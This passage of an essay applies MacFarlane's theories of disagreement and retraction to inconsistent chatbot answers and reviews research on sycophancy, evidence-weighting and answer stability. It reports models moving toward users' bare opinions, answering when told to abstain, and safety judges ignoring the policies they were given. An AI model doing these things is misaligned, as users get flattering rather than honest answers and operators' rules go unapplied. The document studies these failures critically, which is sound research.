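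Excluding claims that are necessarily true or false would not help. If a chatbot says in one session that 91 is prime and in another that it isn't, one of the answers is necessarily wrong, and the two clearly contradict each other.

The criteria also exclude some real conflicts, because all of them require a single proposition that one party accepts and the other rejects. If Mary accepts at noon that Socrates is sitting, and Peter denies at midnight that Socrates was sitting twelve hours ago, they disagree about noon, but the proposition Peter rejects is not the one Mary accepted. So none of the three criteria is necessary or sufficient for disagreement. MacFarlane kept Can't Both Be Accurate as a working account because he had nothing better.

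*Assessment Sensitivity* drops the shared proposition and says that two acts conflict if the accuracy of one *precludes* the accuracy of the other. Mary's being right about Socrates at noon precludes Peter's being right, but her being right about the flies does not preclude Tom's being right at midnight, since his claim fails independently of hers. MacFarlane leaves "preclude" undefined because definitions in terms of possibility bring back the problem of the flies. That is unsatisfying in a theory, but a tester can still use the idea by asking whether the first answer, if right, would itself make the second one wrong.

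The book also describes a weaker relation called noncotenability. Two attitudes are noncotenable if a person who holds one could not adopt the other without changing their mind. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and another gives it 80%. Both think rain is fairly likely, but neither could adopt the other's estimate without giving up their own. The attitudes of an atheist and an agnostic are also noncotenable, but the agnostic's suspension of belief would not be inaccurate if the atheist were right. A chatbot that answers a question in one session and says in another that nobody knows the answer goes further than the agnostic, because its second reply is also a claim. If it says only that it isn't sure, the two replies are noncotenable at most.

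### Four views of a changed answer

In the examples so far, only the time or the world differed between the two acts. Some claims seem to depend on a standard as well. Whether licorice is tasty seems to depend on somebody's taste, and whether an explanation is likely seems to depend on somebody's information.

Suppose a chatbot is helping to investigate a server crash. On Monday it has a report that a faulty update went out on the day of the crash, and it says "It is likely that the update caused the crash." On Friday the user adds a log showing that the update arrived an hour after the crash, and the chatbot says "It is not likely that the update caused the crash." Even if each answer fits the evidence the chatbot had that day, there are at least four views on whether both can be right.

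Objectivists hold that "likely" and "tasty" work roughly like "red", in that whether they apply does not depend on what the speaker knows or enjoys. On this view, the claim the system rejected on Friday is the same one it accepted on Monday, so one of its answers is false, however reasonable it was.

This fits badly with how people use the words. People normally call a food tasty if they like it, and it would be odd for someone who can't stand durian to wonder whether it might be tasty anyway. But people like very different foods, so if tastiness were objective, liking something would be a poor guide to it, and we would all be trusting our own taste over everyone else's for no reason. MacFarlane considers whether everyone might simply be overconfident about tastiness, as students were about grammar in an experiment by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. Students who scored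 in the bottom quarter on a grammar test put themselves, on average, around the sixtieth percentile, and they stayed overconfident after seeing other students' answers. MacFarlane finds this explanation hard to believe, since children learn the word when a parent says "tasty!" about food they are enjoying. Similarly, people readily call things likely while admitting that others may know more.

Contextualists treat the standard as part of the claim's content. When a speaker says that apples are delicious, the claim is roughly that apples taste good to that speaker, and "likely" means likely given what the speaker knows. On this view, the chatbot has made two compatible claims, one about Monday's information and one about Friday's.

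That verdict seems sensible for the chatbot, but it causes problems in other cases. Suppose someone says that the thieves are likely to be in Mexico by now, and a listener replies that this isn't likely at all, because witnesses have just seen them heading north towards Oregon. The listener seems to contradict the speaker, who would normally back down. But if the speaker's claim had been only about their own information, the listener would have had no reason to deny it, and the speaker no reason to retract it. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement.

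Under what MacFarlane calls nonindexical contextualism, the content stays the same from speaker to speaker, but the speaker's standard determines whether the assertion is accurate. On Friday the chatbot rejects the same claim it accepted on Monday, and both acts are accurate given the information it had on each day. The chatbot could say on Friday that what it said on Monday is false, without implying that Monday's assertion was inaccurate. "Likely" then works much as "Joe is sitting" does for those who accept tensed propositions. Once Joe stands up, the proposition is false, but someone who asserted it while he was sitting does not need to correct it.

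Relativists, including MacFarlane, judge accuracy by the standard of whoever is assessing the claim. This adds a context of assessment, the situation from which someone judges an assertion, to the context of use in which the speaker made it. The two views differ in one subscript:

nonindexical contextualism: accepting p is accurate if and only if p is true at ⟨w_U, s_U⟩

relativism: accepting p is accurate, as assessed from A, if and only if p is true at ⟨w_U, s_A⟩

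Here w_U is the world in which the speaker makes the claim, s_U is the speaker's standard at that time, and s_A is the assessor's standard. For "likely", the standard is a body of information.

Someone who has seen the log judges Monday's answer inaccurate and Friday's accurate, while someone who has seen only the report would judge the reverse. Nobody can judge both accurate, because no proposition is both true and false relative to one body of information. A relativist therefore says the answers conflict from every context of assessment.

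This is still a weaker conflict than the objectivist sees. If one person judges Monday's answer by Monday's information and another judges Friday's answer by Friday's information, both answers pass. An objectivist would say that one of them fails no matter who is judging. MacFarlane regards the difference as a merit, since a disagreement about licorice does seem less robust than one about the age of the earth.

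### Knowledge claims

The same four views apply to "know", with a different standard. Suppose a man remembers getting two dollars in change at breakfast and says he knows he has two dollars in his pocket. When asked whether he knows nobody has picked his pocket since, he says no. But if somebody had, the money would be gone, so it seems he doesn't know he has it.

An objectivist has to say that he made a mistake. A sceptic will say that he never knew about the money, and a dogmatist will say that he does know about the pickpockets. Contextualists say that knowing something requires ruling out the *relevant* alternatives, and the question about pickpockets made a new alternative relevant. On their view, he was right to say "I know" before the question and would be right to say "I don't know" after it.

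The objection is that people don't defend themselves this way. Someone who says he knows he has two dollars in his pocket, and then hears that the notes could be counterfeit, either defends the claim or withdraws it. It would be strange for him to reply that he meant only that he could rule out the alternatives that were relevant a minute ago. A relativist explains this by saying that the assessor's situation determines which alternatives count, so the new doubt applies to the old claim too.

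A chatbot may say "yes" when a user asks whether it knows something, then back down when the user asks "Are you sure?". On a contextualist reading, the follow-up can change which doubts are relevant, so the two replies need not conflict. A tester comparing knowledge claims therefore has to keep the doubts raised the same in both conversations.

### Sharing a standard within a conversation

Contextualists can recover some of the lost disagreement by holding that the people in a conversation share one standard. The philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a game with a scoreboard that tracks what the participants take for granted and changes as they talk. Keith DeRose applies this to knowledge. If a sceptic and an opponent debate whether anyone knows anything, a single scoreboard sets how demanding "know" is for both, so one denies exactly what the other affirms. For "likely", the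 scoreboard would hold the information of everyone in the inquiry.

People seem to pay attention to a shared score. Someone may hesitate to call a joke funny around people who didn't laugh, but happily say "I was really amused by it". Similarly, an investigator may not want to call a theory likely when a colleague probably has evidence against it.

But a scoreboard belongs to one conversation, and MacFarlane gives three examples of disagreement across conversations. At ten he used to say that fish sticks are delicious, and he now says that they aren't. He seems to disagree with his past self, though the two aren't in conversation. He can also overhear ten-year-olds calling a knock-knock joke funny and think they are wrong. In the third example, two research groups that have never heard of each other study an epidemic using different evidence. One concludes that it is likely to have spread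 from birds, and the other that it isn't. A reader of both reports would say that the groups disagree, and MacFarlane expects the groups would accept this if they met. Stretching "conversation" to cover these cases wouldn't help, because a shared score makes sense only if conversations have limits.

The research groups are much like two chatbot sessions with different documents. A contextualist could answer that the groups disagree only in their confidence about birds. Nobody could hold both levels of confidence at once, so their attitudes are noncotenable even if their claims are compatible. I think this answer works fairly well for the epidemic example but less well for the thieves example, where the first speaker takes the claim back.

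For a chatbot, the scoreboard view implies that answers in separate sessions conflict only if both sessions use the same standard. Separate conversations between people would share a standard only by luck, but a tester can arrange it for a chatbot by giving both sessions the same documents and earlier messages. The standard can also change within a single session, as it does when the user adds the log on Friday.

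Contextualists can also enlarge the group whose knowledge counts. In MacFarlane's example for "might", Sally says in a coffee queue that Joe might be in China, and a stranger who overhears her says that he can't be, because he doesn't have his visa yet. Sally then admits that she was wrong. To explain this, a contextualist has to count the stranger's knowledge as relevant to Sally's claim. But then Sally was claiming that nobody within earshot had information ruling out China, and she had no grounds for that. The stranger could also have heard a recording a year later, so the group has no obvious limit. Enlarging the group makes it easier to explain why others may reject a claim, but harder to explain why the speaker was entitled to make it.

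The chatbot has the same problem if the user already had the log on Monday but hadn't shared it. If the user's information counts, the chatbot's "likely" was already false on Monday, although the chatbot could not have learned this from the session. A tester who scores the answer as an error is judging it by information the chatbot didn't have.

### Arguing over the standard

People often keep arguing about whether a food is tasty after realizing that their tastes differ. If "tasty" refers to a shared standard and they have none, it is unclear what they are arguing about. One answer is that they are trying to create a standard by talking as if it already existed. Philosophers call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation, because the speakers are using a word to argue over how people should use it.

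Suppose two analysts agree that a storm has a 55% chance of reaching the coast. One calls this likely and the other doesn't. Each may be right by their own threshold, and more weather data wouldn't settle their disagreement. The argument can still be worth having if the town evacuates whenever a storm is "likely" to hit.

In 2006 MacFarlane thought this a decent reply on behalf of the scoreboard view. He is less favorable to it in his 2014 book, where he argues that once both sides can see that no common standard exists, the scoreboard view leaves their claims without a truth value, and it would not be rational to go on making them. He also points out that people say "That's false" in these disputes, which seems to be aimed at the claim and not at the choice of words. If "That's not true" could mean "I wouldn't use that sentence", then "That's not true. But apples are tasty" would have a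 sensible reading, which it doesn't.

Neither objection rules out negotiation in the storm case, where a speaker could naturally say "I wouldn't call that likely". Negotiation may explain some disputes well and others poorly. But it can't explain a conflict between two separate chatbot sessions, because neither session is trying to persuade the other.

The storm example does identify another variable for a tester to fix, the threshold for calling an event "likely". A chatbot that says "likely" in one session and "not likely" in another may have given the event a 55% chance both times and changed only its threshold. Even an objectivist can accept this variation, since how red a thing must be to count as "red" also depends on the occasion. Asking for a probability along with the verdict would show whether the threshold or the estimate had changed.

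### Taking an answer back

Critics have doubted that contexts of assessment make any practical difference. Gareth Evans, for example, denied that it makes sense for correctness to vary with the assessor. MacFarlane takes the worry seriously. He shows that for any theory that uses contexts of assessment, we can build a rival that always judges an assertion from the context in which the speaker made it. The two theories permit exactly the same assertions. Under both, people may call licorice tasty when they like it and may not when they don't. If theories of meaning only had to specify when speakers may assert things, the contexts of assessment that relativism adds to nonindexical contextualism would make no difference.

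MacFarlane finds the difference in what happens afterwards. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, a reply to a book by Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva, states two norms:

- Assertion: make only assertions that are accurate as assessed from your current context.
- Retraction: take back earlier assertions that are not accurate as assessed from your current context.

Suppose Joey loves fish sticks at ten and says they are tasty, but no longer likes them at twenty. According to nonindexical contextualism, his old assertion is judged by the taste he had then, so it was accurate and he can let it stand. According to relativism, it is judged by the taste he has now, so it is inaccurate and he must take it back.

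MacFarlane thinks that people side with relativism here. If reminded that he called fish sticks tasty as a child, he would say that he had been wrong, not that he had only meant they were tasty to him then. Ordinary context-dependent words don't work this way. Someone who says in Phoenix that any local hardware store sells a certain kind of cooler, and in Boston the next day that nobody sells it locally, has nothing to take back.

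Retracting an assertion is different from admitting that one shouldn't have made it. If all the evidence suggests that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, it is reasonable to say so. When Aunt Sally rings to say that he has broken his leg, the speaker withdraws the claim, and other people can no longer rely on it, but the speaker did nothing wrong. A relativist can say the same about Monday's answer on the crash. (Whether a language model can owe anyone a retraction is a further question, which depends on whether one speaker stands behind both answers.)

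Some people do refuse to retract. In an example from Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, Alex says that the keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, doesn't find them, and asks irritably why Alex said that. Alex answers that she only said they might be there, and that they might have been. MacFarlane replies that Alex is mainly defending herself against the charge of speaking irresponsibly, which she can do while giving up the claim. He also allows that Alex may have meant all along that the keys might be there for all she knew. In that case she has no need to retract, because her claim was about what she knew at the time.

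This second reply makes relativism harder to test, since a refusal to retract can always be explained by a different intended claim. But it is useful for writing prompts. If the user asks, "Given the documents above, is it likely that the update caused the crash?", the information is part of the question. Answers based on different documents then address different questions, and the four views differ much less about such cases.

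Relativism has a harder time with an assessor who knows *less* than the original speaker, a problem Richard Dietz raised. In MacFarlane's version, a mathematician proved a theorem yesterday and said that it must be true. Today she has forgotten whether she proved it, refuted it or did neither. Given today's information, the theorem needn't be true, so the simplest form of relativism lets her call yesterday's statement false, which is absurd. MacFarlane answers that the relevant information need not be limited to what the assessor has.

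The same thing can happen with a chatbot if the second session lacks a document that the first one had. In a reversed version of the crash example, the chatbot answers "not likely" in a session with the log, then "likely" in a later session without it. It would be wrong to mark the first answer as inaccurate because the chatbot had less information later. A tester who judges both answers from one standpoint should therefore say whose information that standpoint includes, and recency is a poor reason for choosing it.

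### What makes a difference a disagreement

Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, objects that the formal criterion counts some people as disagreeing when they don't. Suppose someone in Canberra thinks "Sydney is nearby", and someone in Boston thinks "Sydney is not nearby". We can define accuracy for "nearby" as MacFarlane does for "tasty", using the assessor's location as the standard. The thought in Canberra is then inaccurate as assessed from Boston, and the two thoughts can't both be accurate as assessed from any one place. The criterion therefore counts the two people as disagreeing, although they obviously don't.

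Dreier expects MacFarlane to answer that people don't use "nearby" the way a relativist theory describes. But if so, we have to look at how people use the words, not just at the formula, to tell which differences are disagreements.

In the 2006 paper, MacFarlane explained that use in terms of challenges. Someone who makes an assertion has to defend its accuracy if another person challenges it, and each side judges accuracy from its own context. Dreier imagines a game with the same rules, in which people with a headache say "It is throbby in here". When a listener without a headache challenges this, the speaker groans and reaches for the ibuprofen, which proves the assertion accurate in the speaker's context. Both have followed the rules, but the only difference between them is that one has a headache and the other doesn't.

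MacFarlane suggested that disputes about taste have a purpose, because the discomfort of controversy pushes people to bring their standards into line. Dreier thinks this is backwards, because people feel challenged by someone else's opinion of roller coasters only if they already see it as disagreeing with their own, so the feeling can't be what makes it a disagreement.

The later emphasis on retraction answers part of this. People do say that they were wrong about fish sticks, but they don't take back the remark that Sydney was nearby after flying from Canberra to Boston, or take back "throbby" once a headache has gone. Retraction separates the cases, but this doesn't explain why people retract in one and not in the others.

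Dreier's own tentative proposal is that two people disagree when one could not coherently add the other's attitude to their own. The model is a single person with incoherent preferences, such as someone who wants both to take the last dumpling and to be polite, when politeness means leaving it. Dreier points out that contextualists can adopt this account too, by saying that "It's tasty" and "It's not tasty" make compatible claims but express attitudes that don't fit together. In his book, MacFarlane accepts that this is a kind of disagreement, but argues that it is too weak to explain why people say "That's false" or retract.

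Dreier's proposal suggests a simple way to check a chatbot's answers without assuming anything about the model's attitudes. A tester can combine the two answers into a single reply and see whether it makes sense. "It is likely and it is not likely" doesn't make sense, but "It was likely on Monday's evidence and is not likely on Friday's" does. The words added to make the reply acceptable identify the variable that changed, which here is the evidence.

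In *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, Moruzzi raises a different objection, that relativism neglects the purpose of disagreement, which is to reach agreement by reasoning or by looking at the facts. If two people's tastes simply differ, there may be no argument that could bring them to agree.

Moruzzi does defend the claim that relativists can take part in disputes. Ann says that a cappuccino tastes good and Mary says that it is horrible. Linda then persuades them both of relativism. Ann now accepts that Mary's verdict is accurate by Mary's taste, but she doesn't have to withdraw her own. Under the norm of retraction, her assertion is assessed by her current taste, and she still likes the cappuccino.

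Baghramian and Coliva make the related point that two relativists who understood their situation would see no reason to go on arguing. MacFarlane replies that people can stop arguing and still disagree, as he and a neighbour do about climate change. He adds that discussion can change people's tastes, for example when someone points out a flavour they had missed.

Moruzzi's objection has more force for "tasty" than for "likely". If two investigators call different causes likely because they have seen different evidence, they can show each other what they have. Reasoning from the combined evidence is the kind of process he says disagreement aims at, and it would normally bring their views closer together. In the crash example, we would expect anyone who had seen only the report to change their mind on seeing the log.

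### The crash answers under each view

The table marks "yes" where the answers "likely" on Monday and "not likely" on Friday together meet a criterion. Both answers are assumed to be about the same crash, use the same threshold for "likely", and fit the evidence available on the day they were given. For contextualism, the first three entries are "no" because the answers share no proposition. Two claims can conflict without sharing a proposition, as Mary's and Peter's did, so this alone would not show that the chatbot was consistent. But a claim about Monday's information is also compatible with a claim about Friday's, so the later entries are "no" as well.

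The last row shows that the information must also be the same before the two answers contradict each other. The four views disagree about the crash only because the information changed. If both sessions had the same information, "likely" and "not likely" could not both be right on any of the four views, so a tester who can control the information doesn't have to choose among the views.

| | Objectivism | Contextualism | Nonindexical contextualism | Relativism |
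|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/Reject | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not Both Accurate | Yes | No | No | Yes, from any one context of assessment |
| Can't Both Be Accurate | Yes | No | No | Yes, from any one context of assessment |
| Accuracy of one answer precludes accuracy of the other | Yes | No | No | Yes, from any one context of assessment |
| Conflict remains if each answer is judged by its own day's information | Yes | No | No | No |
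| Monday's answer calls for retraction on Friday | Yes, if Friday's is right | No | No | Yes |
| What must be the same, besides the crash and the threshold | Nothing more | The information behind each answer | The information behind each answer | The information used to judge both answers |

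## Whether the model had the same information

The chatbot blamed the update on Monday, then read the log, and on Friday said the update wasn't the cause. It did nothing wrong on either day, even if one of its answers was false. Different answers based on different evidence therefore don't show that a system endorses a contradiction.

Almost anything in the context could count as information, including the way the user phrases the question, so it helps testers to sort added text by how much it should change the answer. Evidence, such as a log file, is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. A bare opinion, such as "I think it was the update", is usually weak evidence, and its weight should depend on how often the person has been right. Irrelevant text, such as a remark about the weather, is equally likely either way and should not change the answer.

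### How far an answer should move

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that MSG is harmful in ordinary amounts. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A user then pastes in a trial result that would be four times as probable if MSG were harmful as if it were not. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63, so the model should change its verdict from "probably not harmful" to "probably harmful".

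Now suppose the user only says that MSG is harmful, and that users are right about such things 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.39. If the user says that MSG is safe, the odds are divided by 1.5 and the probability falls to 0.22.

| Added to the context | Likelihood ratio | Probability that MSG is harmful | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.30 | Probably not harmful |
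| The trial result | 4 | 0.63 | Probably harmful |
| "MSG is harmful" | 1.5 | 0.39 | Probably not harmful |
| "MSG is safe" | 1/1.5 | 0.22 | Probably not harmful |
| A remark about the weather | 1 | 0.30 | Probably not harmful |

Both users should hear that MSG probably isn't harmful. Each reply in Pres and colleagues' pair instead confirms that user's own view. At least one answer is therefore sycophantic, because it moved much further toward the user's view than a bare opinion warrants. A model could acceptably put the probability of harm at 0.39 for one user and 0.22 for the other, so an invariance test should require the same verdict here, but not the same confidence.

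If a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, whichever answer is true, its likelihood ratio is p/(1 − p). The model should therefore switch to the source's answer only if p is greater than its confidence in its own. Here the model is 70% confident that MSG isn't harmful, so it should change its answer only for someone who is right more than 70% of the time.

But if the model is close to undecided, even a weak opinion can justifiably change its answer. Starting from 0.45, the same two users would move the probability to 0.55 and 0.35, and the verdicts would differ. A tester therefore can't conclude from opposite answers that the model is sycophantic without knowing how confident it was before either user spoke.

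The multiplication also assumes that each piece of evidence is new. If a user says three times that MSG is harmful and the model counts each statement separately, the ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the probability reaches 0.59. But people who believe something will repeat it whether or not it is true, so the repetitions should barely change the probability.

### When a user's word is good evidence

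The likelihood ratio has to be judged case by case, because Bayes' rule doesn't supply it. A user who says the office is shut may be standing at the door, and if so, the model should accept the report. The same user's opinion on the capital of Australia adds almost nothing to what the model learned in training. People usually know their own symptoms and files best, but they are often unreliable about what the symptoms mean.

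Testers can address this by avoiding questions on which users know more than the model. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to users, uses claims about the wider world, on which a user is unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks. The prompts express support for a claim without giving reasons, and a filter removes any that contain new evidence. The paper's example of what to exclude is a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis. These restrictions make changes in the model's answers easier to interpret, but readers can then infer little from the score about conversations in which the user knows something the model doesn't.

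A tester can also state the source's reliability in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) did this with statements such as "This source has been correct on 80% of previous questions". For a yes-or-no question, that reliability would give a likelihood ratio of 4. The paper's questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where a source's answer can be stronger evidence. If a source is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong options, its answer favours the option it names over any other by a ratio of 0.4/(0.6/9), or 6, so even a source that is usually wrong can be quite good evidence.

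Shapira and colleagues also argue that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. A reliable source is sometimes wrong, and a model that follows it in those cases has made a reasonable mistake. Many sycophancy tests count every change to a wrong answer as a failure, which is fair only if the prompt gave no good reason to change.

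*BASIL* (2025) compares a model's new probability with the one given by Bayes' rule. Sycophancy increased the error when a model had already updated too much on the evidence, but nearly always reduced it when the model had updated too little, because it moved the probability in the right direction, though for a bad reason. A more accurate probability therefore doesn't prove that the model updated correctly on the evidence.

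### How far models follow the user

In their main experiments, Shapira and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim in favour of the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and varied who made the claim. All four sometimes adopted the wrong answer when the user made the claim, but they did so far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or the result of a lookup tool. The higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often they adopted its answer. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option.

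This is roughly what Bayes' rule recommends, except that the models give bare opinions too much weight. It also fits badly with the common explanation that models agree with users in order to please them. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both. But training on human approval could have produced a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer, so the result is stronger evidence against the models trying to please their audience than against approval training as the origin of the behaviour.

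The comparison between models is less reassuring. On a mixed set, in which half the added claims corrected the model's mistakes, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. A sycophancy test would put Opus 5 far ahead. But when the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 barely distinguished between the two kinds of source. This may be partly justified, since a model that is 99% sure of a calculation shouldn't give it up for a source that is right 95% of the time. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how strongly they hold their first answers.

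*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second message to separate giving in to pressure from updating on evidence. If the model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?". If the first answer is wrong, the model gets a reference note that supports the right one. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when it saw the note. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.1% and 53.7%. These are small models, but the test shows that a single rate of changed answers is uninformative because good and bad changes can both be common in the same model.

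The same note had less effect when the user presented it as their own opinion, beginning with "I think". Corrections fell from 60.7% to 53.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.7% to 40.0% for Qwen3-8B. Some drop is reasonable, because a reference is normally more reliable than a user's recollection. But if the text contains an argument the model can check, it shouldn't matter much who wrote it. On one dataset, which consists of maths problems with worked solutions, Qwen3-8B's corrections still fell from 67.3% to 59.2%.

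It is harder to say how much weight a user's opinion deserves on a moral question. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke et al., 2026) reports on 48,000 simulated conversations with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. Each dilemma included a consideration for some action and one against it. In some versions, the user said "I think I should" or "I think I should not" take the action. This moved the models' judgements towards the user's view by up to 6.5% on average and also changed the reasons they gave. Chat about the weather had no such effect.

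Presenting the two considerations in the opposite order changed the judgement in 13–22% of cases. This figure counts changes in both directions, so it includes any that would have happened on a simple repeat. The 6.5% for the user's opinion is a net shift in one direction, in which random changes would largely cancel out, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that order matters more than opinion. Tennant and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero to limit random changes, but note that commercial models still vary somewhat at that setting and that cost prevented more repeats.

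The smaller figure is also harder to interpret. Someone who says which way they lean on a decision in their own life may reveal something relevant, such as what they could live with. That could justify different advice, but not calling the same argument strong for one user and weak for another.

Users also reveal information about themselves without stating an opinion on the question. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar and colleagues, 2025) examines factual questions that contain cues about the user's persona. According to *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it shows that such cues can make a model's answers less accurate. This is a clearer fault than following a user's opinion, because the user's identity is normally not evidence about a matter of fact.

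### Text that should change nothing

*StabilityBench* turns ordinary test questions into short conversations. In one version, a simulated user first chats with the model and reveals details such as a first language, level of education or insurance status. In another, the conversation contains a "bait", which may be a wrong answer, a false remark, the question "Are you sure?" or related text that doesn't give the answer away. Kondrup and colleagues tested nine models on two sets of maths problems, a set of health questions and a set of harmful requests.

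The main measure is the share of originally correct answers that became incorrect. It exceeded 15% in every model family for all four kinds of bait. On the health questions, related text had the largest effect, at 27.2%. With simulated users, up to 12.5% of the good responses to harmful requests became bad, as did more than 17% of those to the health questions.

These rates include changes that would happen by chance. If a model gets each question right nine times in ten, asking again turns 10% of its correct answers into incorrect ones. The additions were also probably not all neutral. A language model judged that every altered health question still set the same task, but the best advice on whether to see a specialist may well depend on whether the user has insurance. For the harmful requests, the same judge accepted only 35% of the altered versions. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this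 partly to the judge refusing to assess such material, and they say the results need checking on other safety tests.

Meaningless text avoids the question of relevance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the words and 20 times with them, using ten different strings. For each question i they computed Δᵢ, the change in the share of correct answers, and then averaged its size over all N questions, ignoring the sign:

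instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

They also reported the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. These measures can diverge. Suppose accuracy falls by 80 points on five of 100 questions, rises by 80 points on another five and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 8% and the worst tenth loses 40 points on average.

Since 20 answers give only a rough estimate, both measures would be above zero even if the words had no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore resampled the answers given without the words to estimate how high the measures would be with no effect, and subtracted that estimate. After this correction, GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was unchanged by the added words, but its instability was 4.3% and its worst tenth lost 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with an instability of at most 4.9% and a worst-tenth loss of at most 12.2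 points on any benchmark. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on the worst tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. The affected questions mostly differed between models. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected, so differing interpretations probably don't explain the changes. A model's own uncertainty predicted the changes better, but only modestly (it had a correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change). Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%. A model may therefore appear stable in a test with reasoning switched on but be less stable in a product that leaves it off to save money.

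Instability of this kind can serve as a warning that an answer is wrong. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, add a sentence that is on the topic but doesn't help, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP a singer released in 2019. Their measure, C3, compares the model's answers with and without such sentences:

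C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original question, answers pooled over all the added sentences)

D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1, so a C3 of 1 means the added sentences made no overall difference. Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers under each condition and checked whether correct answers had higher scores. On simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 91.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% when the score was agreement among repeated answers to one prompt. On SimpleQA, the corresponding figures were 82.3% and 79.2%.

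The study covers 26 models, but ten of them were tested on only one of the six benchmarks, a set of high-school statistics questions. On that benchmark, C3 did little better than a coin toss, averaging 59.7% over the other 16 models. Wu and colleagues find that newer models have higher C3 scores on it and describe them as more credible. Higher scores do mean steadier answers, but on these questions steadiness is only a weak sign that the answers are right.

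C3 can also miss instability. Suppose a model answers NBC half the time and ABC half the time. One added sentence makes it always answer NBC, and another makes it always answer ABC. The pooled answers are still half and half, so C3 is 1. Zhang and colleagues average the effects of their ten strings before ignoring the sign, so opposite effects on a single question could cancel in their measure too. Comparing the answers under each added text separately would avoid this.

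Repeating a statement in the prompt should also change little. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) study prompts that state the same answer over and over. In a transformer, each word's new vector draws on an average of the words before it, so each further copy of a sentence changes that average less. Hu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model with unlimited context, the internal state settles as the number of copies grows, at a point that depends on the question. For some questions no amount of repetition would change the answer, while for others enough repetition always would.

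The examples include answers that flip immediately and others that flip only after many repetitions. A late flip is more clearly a failure, because the user's first statement might have given the model some information, but the twentieth adds none. The proof doesn't show that models discount repetition correctly, since the effect of repetition can have a limit and still be much too large.

### Answers that fail to change

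An answer can also stay the same when it should change. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, which the solver can use to work out how to translate new sentences. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti*, meaning "is". Without that example, two of the questions seem unsolvable.

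The researchers scored each example by how many questions need a word found in no other example, then deleted the highest-scoring example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one deletion made some question unanswerable by this criterion. The researchers gave the altered puzzles to three leading models and told them to abstain if the information was insufficient. The models rarely abstained and often still answered correctly.

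A test that only compared answers would count this as a success, because the answer is correct and doesn't change. The fault, if there is one, is that the models answered when the instructions told them to abstain. They may have drawn on training data that included the puzzles, which are public, or other text in the language. They may also have reconstructed the missing word from related forms, in which case the question was answerable. Majmudar and Filatova treat separate written words as the units of information, and acknowledge that this misses clues inside words. So the results are stronger evidence that models use information beyond the supplied text than that they ignore the text.

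New information may have no effect when a model is already confident. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether a user's request was safe. Some requests contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Explaining the new terms raised the judges' F1 scores by 0.06 on average. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed unsafe requests and false alarms. Explanations of unrelated terms did no noticeable harm. On a multilingual set, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

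That is how a good reasoner should behave. But the judges mostly didn't follow safety policies that differed from what they had learned in training, such as one that counts requests about alcohol as unsafe. Alloula and colleagues describe this too as Bayesian updating, with a prior so strong that the stated policy hardly changes it. That description excuses the judges too easily, because the policy defines "unsafe" for the task rather than offering evidence about whether alcohol is dangerous. A judge can apply the definition without changing any belief about alcohol, so a strong prior doesn't justify ignoring it.

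### Training for invariance

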